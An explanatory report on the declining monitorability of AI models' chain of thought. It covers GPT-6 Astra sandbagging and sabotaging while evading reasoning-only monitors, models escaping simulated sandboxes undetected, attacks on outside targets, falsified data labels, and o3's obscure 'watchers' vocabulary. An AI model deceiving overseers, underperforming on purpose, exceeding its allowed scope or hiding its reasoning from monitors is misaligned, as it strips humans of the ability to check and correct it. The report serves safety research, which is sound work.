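The CoT-only monitor had a recall of 100% when the instructions did not mention monitoring. OpenAI then told Astra that a monitor would read only its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, though nobody had asked it to hide anything, and the monitor's recall fell substantially. Some successful attacks at the highest effort settings contained no written reasoning. The full-context monitor still caught every attack because the actions were plainly incriminating.

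This is worrying because future models will probably assume that somebody is reading their reasoning, even if their instructions don't mention it. But in a test of deliberate underperformance on exam questions, telling Astra about the monitor made little difference unless OpenAI also told it to avoid detection.

OpenAI also gave the models ordinary programming work with a secret sabotage task attached, and removed the secret instruction from the record before the monitor read it. Astra evaded CoT-only monitors much more often than Sol, especially at low reasoning effort and when it had step-by-step guidance. At higher effort in a related test, it still sometimes mentioned the secret task by mistake. A sensitive full-context monitor built for the sabotage test caught almost everything, though OpenAI prints one example it missed. The production system did less well by a stricter standard, since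 Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert, which pages the security team.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a task. If a model sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities, its developer could conclude that it needs fewer safeguards. Sandbagging is difficult to detect from actions alone, because a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an accidental one.

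OpenAI told the models to sandbag on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then measured recall on the questions that a model had answered correctly under normal instructions but incorrectly when told to sandbag. It also ran a test with 50 programming tasks. It used two monitors. One read only the reasoning and looked specifically for sandbagging. The other, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, read the whole record.

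| Task | Monitor | Instruction to the model | Recall for Astra | Recall for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Reasoning only | Sandbag and avoid detection | Below 11% | Nearly 100% |
| Exam questions | Production, first layer | Sandbag, with or without hiding it | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Programming | Reasoning only | Sandbag and avoid detection | 0% | Sol did not sandbag |
| Programming | Production, first layer | Sandbag | Below 50% | Sol did not sandbag |
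| Programming | Production, first layer | Sandbag and avoid detection | 2.1% | Sol did not sandbag |

The production monitor missed nearly all the sandbagging on exam questions by both models, even though the specialised monitor could detect Sol's from its reasoning. Better instructions for the production monitor might reduce this weakness. The fall from nearly 100% to below 11% is harder to repair because Astra left the evidence out of its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried to sandbag in secret.

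The same ability could distort tests of monitorability. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on the impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught less of its cheating than when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable. Asking for more monitorability did not raise the monitor's recall above its usual level. Sol's results barely changed either way. A model with this ability could therefore appear less monitorable than it is, which is harmless, but its developer can't make it more monitorable simply by asking.

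### Reasoning that Astra could not hide

OpenAI's most encouraging result came from a test of whether models could do mathematics in secret. OpenAI gave the models a software task along with a mathematics problem that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. The model had to hide the numerical answer in its code without the monitor detecting it. Sol failed almost completely at some problems that it could solve when they were its only task. Astra solved them, but the full-context monitor always detected the irrelevant mathematics.

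OpenAI infers that Astra cannot hide the reasoning steps it needs inside text that appears to be about something else (steganography). If so, the misbehaviour that monitors miss may be mainly the kinds that require no written reasoning.

That category is growing. UK AISI estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon on mathematics at 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 for Sol. Harmful work can also require written reasoning, none of which has to be incriminating. An agent preparing to sabotage a company's software might write pages about how the software fits together, as an honest engineer would, and never write down why it wanted to know. The mathematics test could not detect this, because any work on the secret problem looked out of place in a programming job and the monitor was told to look for it. The result is good evidence that Astra has no general-purpose private code, but weaker evidence that a harmful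 plan would be visible among legitimate work.

### Misbehaviour that nobody requested

Almost all of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to misbehave. They show what Astra can do, but even a model that is very good at evading its monitors might be safe if it never tried to.

There is less evidence about what Astra does unprompted. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said that Astra can sandbag without detection and that it feels as if it sometimes does. The second claim is an impression rather than a measurement, and it is hard to confirm or rule out because the sandbagging monitors performed poorly.

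The system card also includes tests by outside evaluators. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500. In a subset of runs especially likely to lead to such attacks, Astra's reasoning always included discussion of what was in scope, which would have given a monitor relevant evidence.

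Astra did better in other tests. In a simulated AI company, UK AISI found very few refusals and no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, set a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate as substantial evidence about its alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often showed that it recognised a test.

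### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI attributes the decline mostly to Astra's greater capability. The company is fairly confident that it did not grade the reasoning directly to any significant extent, and quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability. Korbak, then working on the question at OpenAI, said that controllability had risen over several generations of models, along with their capability without chain-of-thought reasoning.

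In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training carries over to new situations. The bet depends on not basing the training reward on the model's reasoning. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users largely to protect that reasoning from pressure to look good.

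Pachocki now says that OpenAI can rely on CoT monitoring less and less, for three reasons. Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Models are also better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, agents now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

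Reasoning gets mixed with supervised work because of how companies train and use models, and greater intelligence alone would not cause this. Pachocki's account therefore leaves some room for the main rival explanation, that OpenAI changed something in Astra's training or design that made the model harder to monitor.

Several facts support that explanation. Astra's no-CoT ability rose more than its general improvement would suggest. OpenAI's March study found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, but Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning. A steady gain in capability doesn't readily explain this reversal. Astra also uses a limited amount of recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation before it writes. Its pretraining data may have included more text about companies reading models' reasoning, and accidental grading, which OpenAI and Anthropic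 had discovered before, could have gone unnoticed again.

These facts don't establish a cause. The jump in no-CoT ability could be partly measurement error, since UK AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training. Pachocki has said that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which limits how much recurrent depth could have contributed. A more capable model might also learn more from the same reinforcement learning, including how to control its reasoning.

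In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026) gave some support to both sides. No-CoT capability improved with some changes to architecture and with lower perplexity, meaning that the pretrained model predicted text better. Controllability could rise with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models.

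So the decline probably has several causes. Developers are unlikely to give up better pretraining, because it is close to what people mean by a more capable model, but they have more choice over architecture, reinforcement learning and model-written data. The study's overall forecast is still that the chain of thought will become less useful to monitors as companies scale up their models.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

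The most direct evidence would come from training pairs of models that differ in one respect. A developer could train the same model with and without recurrent depth, using the same data and reinforcement learning, and compare the two on no-CoT capability and controllability. Similar scores would largely rule out recurrent depth as a cause of the decline. The same approach would work for testing the effects of model-written training data and of pretraining text about monitoring reasoning. These experiments are expensive at full scale, and results from small models might not apply to larger ones.

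OpenAI could gather evidence more cheaply by testing versions of Astra saved at different points in its training. It could look for when controllability began to rise and check which tasks and graders it had added by then. A gradual rise across all kinds of task would make capability a more plausible cause, while a sudden rise after one new set of tasks would suggest that those tasks were responsible.

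Other developers' models provide a third comparison. If capability is the main cause of the decline, models of similar ability should be similarly hard to monitor, whoever built them. If Astra is much harder to monitor than those models, OpenAI's choices are probably responsible. The comparison requires running the same tests on every model, and the results for Anthropic's models need careful interpretation because Anthropic accidentally graded some of their reasoning during training.

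If OpenAI is right that monitorability falls simply because models get better, that would be worse for safety than a training mistake or a harmful design, which a company could undo. Every developer would face the same loss, and the only remedies would be to find other ways of checking models or to stop making them more capable. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline beyond a limit.

### The trend across developers

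By December 2026, UK AISI had tested enough unreleased models to compare companies. It published the results in Taylor and colleagues' report on trends in monitorability. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, gives the main figures.

If written reasoning stops being useful for monitoring models, the obvious fallback is to monitor their actions. One experiment tested this by having models try to get out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for the newest model tested, code-named DERWENT, whose developer UK AISI did not disclose.

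The 45% is a share of the escape attempts Mythos 5.2 made. It refused in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes happened in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The Institute also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and customers would use a more restricted model. Neither point removes the concern, because the measure is meant to show what a monitor would catch if the model tried to escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

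This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra's actions were easier to read than Sol's. The two results concern different models and tasks, and some of Astra's improvement came from hiding things badly. Together they suggest that action monitoring is a useful fallback against complicated or obviously harmful acts, but is less dependable against simple acts that could pass for normal work.

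Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote during one test that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. The figures in 凤凰网科技 do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

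The trend appears at three companies, which is evidence against explaining it entirely by a decision at OpenAI. This does not prove that capability is the only cause, since the companies use similar methods and could have made similar choices. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

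## Models that reason without writing, through pretraining and looped layers

Developers can reduce a model's need to write by improving pretraining, which lets the model do more with the computing steps it already has, or by changing the architecture, which can give it more steps before it writes. OpenAI did both with Astra, and people still disagree about how much each contributed to the fall in monitorability.

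### Why an ordinary transformer has to write

Almost every current language model is a transformer. Information in a transformer moves up through the layers, or sideways when a layer looks up activations computed for earlier tokens, but never back down. A 40-layer transformer can therefore run at most 40 layers in sequence before it has to write a token and read it back.

Serial depth is the number of computing steps a model can take in sequence, each using the result of the one before, before it must write a token. This limits some tasks much more than others. A model can add up 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. But following a trail of 1,000 clues, each giving the location of the next, takes 1,000 rounds, and doing more work in parallel doesn't help.

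In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind turned the think-out-loud argument of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* into something a developer can calculate. They break a network down into operations on one or two numbers and look for the longest path that does not pass through a readable token.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer takes two steps, multiplying and then applying a simple function. The second takes four, because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the function. The output takes three steps to multiply and add, so the depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, the same method gives an upper limit of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662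 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high.

Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer in its own paper on serial depth:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up. A model with 40 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 40 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 3,280. Doubling this model's layers would double its depth, but doubling d would raise it by only about 5%.

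Depth has therefore grown slowly in open-weight models, even as they have become much more capable. Redwood found none with a depth above about 17,000, and would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that. Developers have instead let models write for longer, which adds sequential computation in a form that people can read.

Some models are exceptions. Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has unusually high depth for its number of layers because some of them carry a running state from token to token, which Redwood finds somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has high depth, but Redwood attributes this to a flaw in its definition of depth, since the extra steps do very little computation.

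A low depth means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but not that anyone can follow them. Redwood treats a token as readable if the model learned to use it by imitating human material in pretraining, even if later training has made the chain of thought close to gibberish.

Developers also can't infer a model's dangerous abilities directly from its depth. Complexity theorists believe that shallow circuits cannot solve certain planning problems in general. This supports the idea that planning needs depth, but developers can't use it to calculate how many layers a model would need to plan a theft of its own weights.

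### Looped layers and latent reasoning

A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times for each token. Suppose a model has 10 layers that run once, then 20 that run r times, then another 10 that run once. Its depth is 10 + 20r + 10 layers. With r = 1, it is an ordinary 40-layer model. Its depth rises to 100 layers with r = 4 and 2,020 with r = 100, but it still stores only 40 layers of weights.

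Looping is commercially attractive because a small model can do the work of a larger one. Each extra pass through the 20 layers takes computing time, but the added depth needs no more weights. Looping doesn't have to increase depth, either. Redwood gives the example of replacing a 120-layer model with one that runs 60 layers twice.

After a looped model writes a token, it starts again at the bottom of the stack. Full latent reasoning removes this restart by feeding the activations from the top of the stack back in at the bottom as the input to the next step, so the model's depth grows with the number of steps.

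| Design | Layers in sequence between readable tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with 40 layers, however much it writes | 40 |
| Looped transformer, r = 4 | 100 |
| Looped transformer, r = 100 | 2,020 |
| Latent reasoning with 40 layers, 50 steps | 2,000 |
| Latent reasoning with 40 layers, 1,000 steps | 40,000 |

A heavily looped model can therefore do as much hidden sequential work as a model that takes a moderate number of latent steps. But a developer can state r in advance, while latent reasoning can continue for as long as the task does.

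A latent reasoner might also write ordinary text while it works, but Redwood still counts its depth as high because the hidden state connects one step to the next. This may be the most misleading case for someone running a monitor, since the text might still look normal. Memory can have a similar effect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if a system saves activations and reads them back in later sessions, the size of the network no longer limits the system's depth.

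### From Coconut to Ouro

Coconut, published by Hao and colleagues at Meta in December 2024, is the best-known early demonstration of latent reasoning in a language model. It feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input, as a "thought", without choosing a word. In February 2025, Geiping and colleagues described a recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion parameters that loops some of its middle layers, and can loop them more times for problems that require more computation.

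华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an article by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, traces looping back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Its more recent examples include ByteDance's Ouro, Google's Mixture-of-Recursions and the open-weight Nanbeige4.2-3B.

Work on latent reasoning has also continued. One 2026 method, abstract chain of thought, gives a model new tokens that have no human meaning. Another, the full-bandwidth transformer, carries a hidden state forward through the entire text. Redwood uses the second as its main example of a worrying design, because scaling it up would produce far greater depth than any current open-weight model has.

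Users can change the number of loops in Ouro after training, which made it possible to test how looping affects monitoring. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave two Ouro models questions along with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. They told the models not to reveal what had determined their answers. A monitor checked whether the written reasoning disclosed that the model had relied on the guess, and the scoring adjusted for questions the model could have answered without it.

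For the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, running eight loops instead of the usual four cut the monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five kinds of task changed little. The models answered about as well as before on most tasks, so the extra loops had not simply confused them. In some transcripts, a model running more loops treated the guess as a way to check its own answer, or didn't mention it.

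This is fairly good evidence that extra depth can make hiding easier, because the weights stayed the same and only the number of loops changed. But the decline appeared when the researchers told the models to conceal something, and eight loops is twice the number Ouro normally uses. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no sign that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. That comparison is noisier because the models also differ in their training data. Outsiders can test only small looped models, and a large one might behave differently.

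### The dispute over Astra

Two days before Astra's release, *The Information* quoted an anonymous source who said the model used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

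Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They thought that if OpenAI made looping normal, other companies might copy it and go further, until nobody could read how their models reasoned. Disclosure was also somewhat awkward because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki had co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes like this one.

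Pachocki did not deny the recurrence but replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI staff said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that the story had caused undue alarm.

A full latent reasoner would be many times deeper than GPT-4, so if Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is not one. But the figure doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than the models immediately before it, which matters more for explaining a sudden fall in monitorability. Redwood thinks those models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4 and its predecessor was two-thirds as deep as GPT-4, depth tripled in one generation. Redwood estimates that even a doubling would equal years of depth growth in ordinary transformers.

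Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, argues that the alarm about looping was mistaken and questions whether the design has anything to do with hidden reasoning. According to 华尔街见闻, Raschka concludes that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning. Luna, a smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family, used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer tokens.

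This is a reasonable explanation of why Astra's reasoning is shorter, but it only partly addresses the safety concern. A monitor loses the same evidence whether the missing text was corrected mistakes or steps the model now takes internally. The explanation also doesn't account for why, on some tests, even Astra's long reasoning was less informative than Sol's.

The public evidence on Astra's architecture doesn't settle whether looping contributes a little or a lot. The fear that Astra will set a precedent is better supported, because a company that has built a profitable looped model can try more loops in the next one without inventing anything.

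### Perplexity and the pretraining route

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. To calculate it, researchers take the probability p that the model gave to each actual next token, average −ln p over all the tokens, and raise e to that average. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

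Lowering perplexity can also improve a model's ability to reason without writing, because during pretraining the model can't write out intermediate steps before predicting the next token. For example, if a passage reads "The train left at 9.40 and took 85 minutes, so it arrived at", the next words are "11.05". The writer did the sum without showing it, and training rewards the model for predicting the answer, so the model has to do the sum within its forward passes. Human writing contains many conclusions whose working isn't shown, and predicting each one gives the model practice at unwritten reasoning.

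Training can reduce a model's need for written reasoning without adding layers. Serial depth limits how many steps a model can take, but training affects how much the model does in each step. A model that has learned that 12 × 12 is 144 can retrieve the answer in one step, while another would need several. Redwood mentions a 2024 method by Deng and colleagues that trains models to do several steps of written reasoning in a single forward pass. The method doesn't change serial depth, so a company could report the same depth for two models even if one needed far less written reasoning.

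OpenAI's November finding that lower perplexity is linked to no-CoT capability fits this explanation and weakens any claim that architecture alone is responsible. OpenAI calls no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, and neither measures how often a monitor would miss misbehaviour.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) argues for the same link using evidence from several sources. It finds a strong correlation between the perplexity of a base model (a model after pretraining but before later training) and what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. It adds that architectural changes such as looping can raise this ability further.

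This correlation does not isolate the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, have more layers and come from more experienced developers. But the explanation from pretraining is plausible and OpenAI's study supports it, so the connection is probably real. The strength of the effect matters more for planning, and estimating it will require measurements from more than one company.

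### How long models can think without writing

The no-CoT time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by Gould, Ward and colleagues, estimated it for many models using a large set of benchmarks. The researchers took questions with roughly known human completion times, made each model answer immediately, and fit a curve of its success rate against human time. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

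In September, the *Think Fast* team ran Astra on 37 of these benchmarks and reported the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. OpenAI does not offer the public a mode with reasoning switched off, so the team used low reasoning effort and instructed Astra to give its answer as the first token of its reply, which it almost always did.

Compared with GPT-5.5, Astra improved most on tasks in which each step depends on the last:

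| Benchmark, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, visual pattern puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The lookup task tests serial depth almost directly, because the model has to find one item to learn where to look for the next. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. Added depth should produce this result, but better pretraining could too. Astra's small gains on sudoku and KenKen show that it did not become good at every kind of silent reasoning.

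Converting these scores into a time horizon was difficult because the tests had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so the fitted curve was nearly flat and gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. The team did not believe this figure, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

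Other reasonable choices give quite different results. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved gives an estimate of 9.2 minutes, but also discards the evidence of its best performance. Adding only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, gives 43 minutes. One commenter objected that the assumed failures were not data, and the team accepted that the method was not very principled. Overall, the team judges that Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

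That agrees with UK AISI's estimate of about 30 minutes, which covers only mathematics. But UK AISI's test may be contaminated, and the *Think Fast* benchmarks may be too because they are public, which makes the agreement less reassuring. *astra is hard to monitor* estimates that the expected figure, given Astra's general capabilities, was only 5 to 9 minutes.

Even the cautious figures suggest rapid change. The same method put GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes, with an interval from under a minute to about an hour. *Think Fast* gave a median forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If Astra's true horizon is near the middle of its estimated range, it reached in 2026 roughly the horizon forecast for 2030.

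The 50% threshold makes the ability sound more dependable than it is. At an 80% success rate, the method that gave 19 minutes gives Astra a horizon of only about a minute and a half. Its horizon also varies by benchmark, from 15 seconds for KenKen to more than two hours for a task that involves recognising sabotage, so Astra may not be able to silently do everything that a person could do in 20 or 30 minutes.

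Filler text also helped, as Schulz had warned it could. When the team put meaningless counting numbers after the question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points.

### What each route hides from a monitor

Better pretraining first removes written evidence about short tasks. A model needs only a little thought to give a wrong answer on purpose, run a single harmful command or notice that a situation looks like a test. A model with a no-CoT horizon of several minutes may do all of these without writing anything useful to a monitor. Astra's concealed sandbagging on exam questions is an example.

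Commenters on the *Think Fast* team's post disagreed about how much harm this amount of time allows. One argued that four minutes is more than enough for a person to decide to escape and think of harmless-looking ways to explore, and that a model on a long job could repeat such thoughts any number of times. Another replied that even 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning or evading good monitors, if companies are moderately competent.

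The structure of a transformer gives some support to the second view. A model working for a week makes an enormous number of forward passes, but in an ordinary transformer the hidden depth of the whole run is no greater than that of a single pass. The model therefore has to put its intermediate conclusions into text, a file or some other action before it can build on them. These notes would still exist if a careful model made them look innocent, though the monitor's job would be harder.

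Limited looping causes much the same loss, and the loss is greater on problems that need many dependent steps. The loss stays bounded as long as r, the number of loops, does, so if a company keeps r small, its model must still write out reasoning during a long, complicated operation.

Full latent reasoning would be much more damaging because the model could carry a plan through hours of work without writing any of it down. A monitor that read the chain of thought might miss a lengthy intrusion as easily as a single wrong answer, and investigators would have no written record of the reasoning afterwards. Overseers would have to rely on monitoring external actions, which does little against sandbagging.

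The two routes also affect a safety case differently. Schulz's first requirement was evidence that the model cannot do a given dangerous task without its chain of thought. Better pretraining lets models do more of these tasks without one, starting with the easiest, and a developer can find out which by testing each new model. With full latent reasoning, there would be no reason to expect a model to need its chain of thought for any task it could do.

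### Why developers are unlikely to give up better pretraining

Latent reasoning is the more serious threat to monitoring, but it is also easier to avoid, because a company chooses whether to build a looped or latent model and can calculate the model's depth before training. A company that chose an ordinary transformer instead would give up some efficiency, perhaps a lot if competitors did not do the same, but it could still improve its models in other ways. Proposals to limit recurrence rely on companies having this choice.

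In pretraining, developers have no comparable decision to avoid. Companies lower perplexity with more and cleaner data, larger models and better training methods, all of which also improve almost everything customers pay for. To keep no-CoT ability from rising, a developer would have to stop making its base models better at predicting text. A partial alternative is to accept OpenAI's "monitorability tax" and use a smaller model that reasons at greater length.

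The gains also help overseers in one respect, because a monitor that can judge a transcript without writing out its reasoning is quicker to run. *Think Fast* tested the models themselves as monitors that had to answer at once. Astra caught 73% of the cases in one sandbagging test, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5, at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but it did worse than GPT-5.5 at spotting poisoned training data. A monitor of this kind still can't read reasoning that the monitored model never wrote down.

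Since companies will probably keep improving pretraining, they need to know how quickly it is reducing the value of written reasoning. draganover asks every leading developer to publish the relationship between its base models' perplexity and their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship proves stable, a developer could estimate as soon as pretraining ends how much a new model will be able to do without writing out its reasoning. The developer could then decide how far to rely on the model's chain of thought before paying for the rest of the training.

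## Reasoning text that drifts away from plain English

Even when a model has to write its reasoning down, a monitor can use the text only if it can understand it. People often describe this condition as reasoning in English, but the phrase runs together three properties. The text can be in English, it can be in some human language, and its words can keep their public meaning, the one an outside reader would expect. Some invented lines of reasoning show how these come apart:

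| Reasoning text | Share of words in English | What a monitor can make of it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader will check this, so I should hide it. | 100% | The plan is plain |
| The grader will 检查 this, so I should hide it. | 90% | The plan is plain, even to someone who can't read the Chinese for "check" |
| 评分者会检查这个，所以我应该把它藏起来。 | 0% | The plan is plain to a reader of Chinese |
| The scoreboard may vantage this, so disclaim. | 100% | The plan is obscure |

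### Which property monitors need

Most large language models learn several languages in pretraining, so a monitor model can usually follow the Chinese sentence, and a human reviewer can have it translated. Neither has a good way to recover the plan from the last line, which can't be translated with a dictionary. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that a complete private code of this kind would defeat most monitoring.

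Monitors therefore depend mainly on words keeping their usual meanings. Having the reasoning in English matters less, though it may still help. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question. Monitors may likewise judge transcripts less accurately in languages they handle less well, but this is an inference from how models solve problems and doesn't provide an error rate for monitors.

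*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* applies a stricter rule. Its legibility score falls to zero whenever the reasoning leaves the language of the prompt. The paper argues that a monitor should flag an unexpected switch as an anomaly, but accepts that a later version could allow any widely used language. The rule is too blunt to measure readability, because it would fail a model that reasoned in clear English about a Chinese question and would not, on its own, penalise the last line of the table.

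### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented case of mixed languages is R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the right places, so nothing constrained the reasoning itself. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspects that the mixing came from the base model, whose training text was mostly in those two languages.

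For the second model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. Some of them were R1-Zero's own reasoning, which human annotators had filtered and corrected, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

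It added this number directly to the rest of the reward. The effect could be stronger than it looks because the training algorithm rescales rewards. The model tries each question 16 times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose all 16 attempts are correct, but eight are wholly in English and eight are 90% English. The average language reward is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the first eight score +1 and the others score −1. Now suppose all 16 are in English, and a correct answer is worth one point more than a wrong one. If eight are correct, those eight score +1 and the others score −1. On a question the model can already solve, writing a tenth of the words in Chinese can therefore be penalized as much as a wrong answer on a harder question.

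DeepSeek reports that the reward slightly reduced performance. In its comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores stayed about level and coding scores fell a little. The effect on the full-size model is harder to isolate because R1 and R1-Zero differ in several stages of training. R1 did better than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8% against 77.9%) and worse on GPQA (71.5% against 75.8%).

If the loss in performance stays this small in larger models, developers can keep reasoning in one language with little sacrifice. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read. A company that hides raw reasoning from its customers has less commercial reason to do the same.

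One widely discussed result made R1's reasoning look much less legible than it was. Jozdien's paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* used a judge model to score R1's text on 100 science questions, with higher scores for less legible text. The average was 4.30, and 29.4% of the samples scored above 7. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* ran the same code with a different company hosting the model. The average fell to about 2.3, and no sample scored above 5. The share of incorrect answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%, which suggests that the first host had set up the model badly. Jozdien found this convincing and agreed that the paper had not properly supported some of its claims.

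### The private vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3 wrote its reasoning almost entirely in English, but that reasoning was harder to read than R1's. The best-known examples come from an experiment on scheming that OpenAI ran with Apollo Research. The Decoder reported that words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often than in ordinary web text. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times more often.

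The researchers could work out what some of the words meant. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, while "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to go with breaking rules. But the meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" changed from place to place, and phrases such as "disclaim illusions" remained unclear.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up with Apollo, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which looked at versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used these words more frequently, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside its task, such as whoever might be grading or monitoring it. So even if "watchers" has a fairly stable meaning in the finished model, it could have acquired that meaning during training.

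These words are a bigger problem for a monitor than "disclaim illusions", which at least looks wrong. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice them. One of the tests was a repeated game played for points, where "scoreboard" could easily mean the score. A monitor or a person looking for mentions of graders or oversight might miss it.

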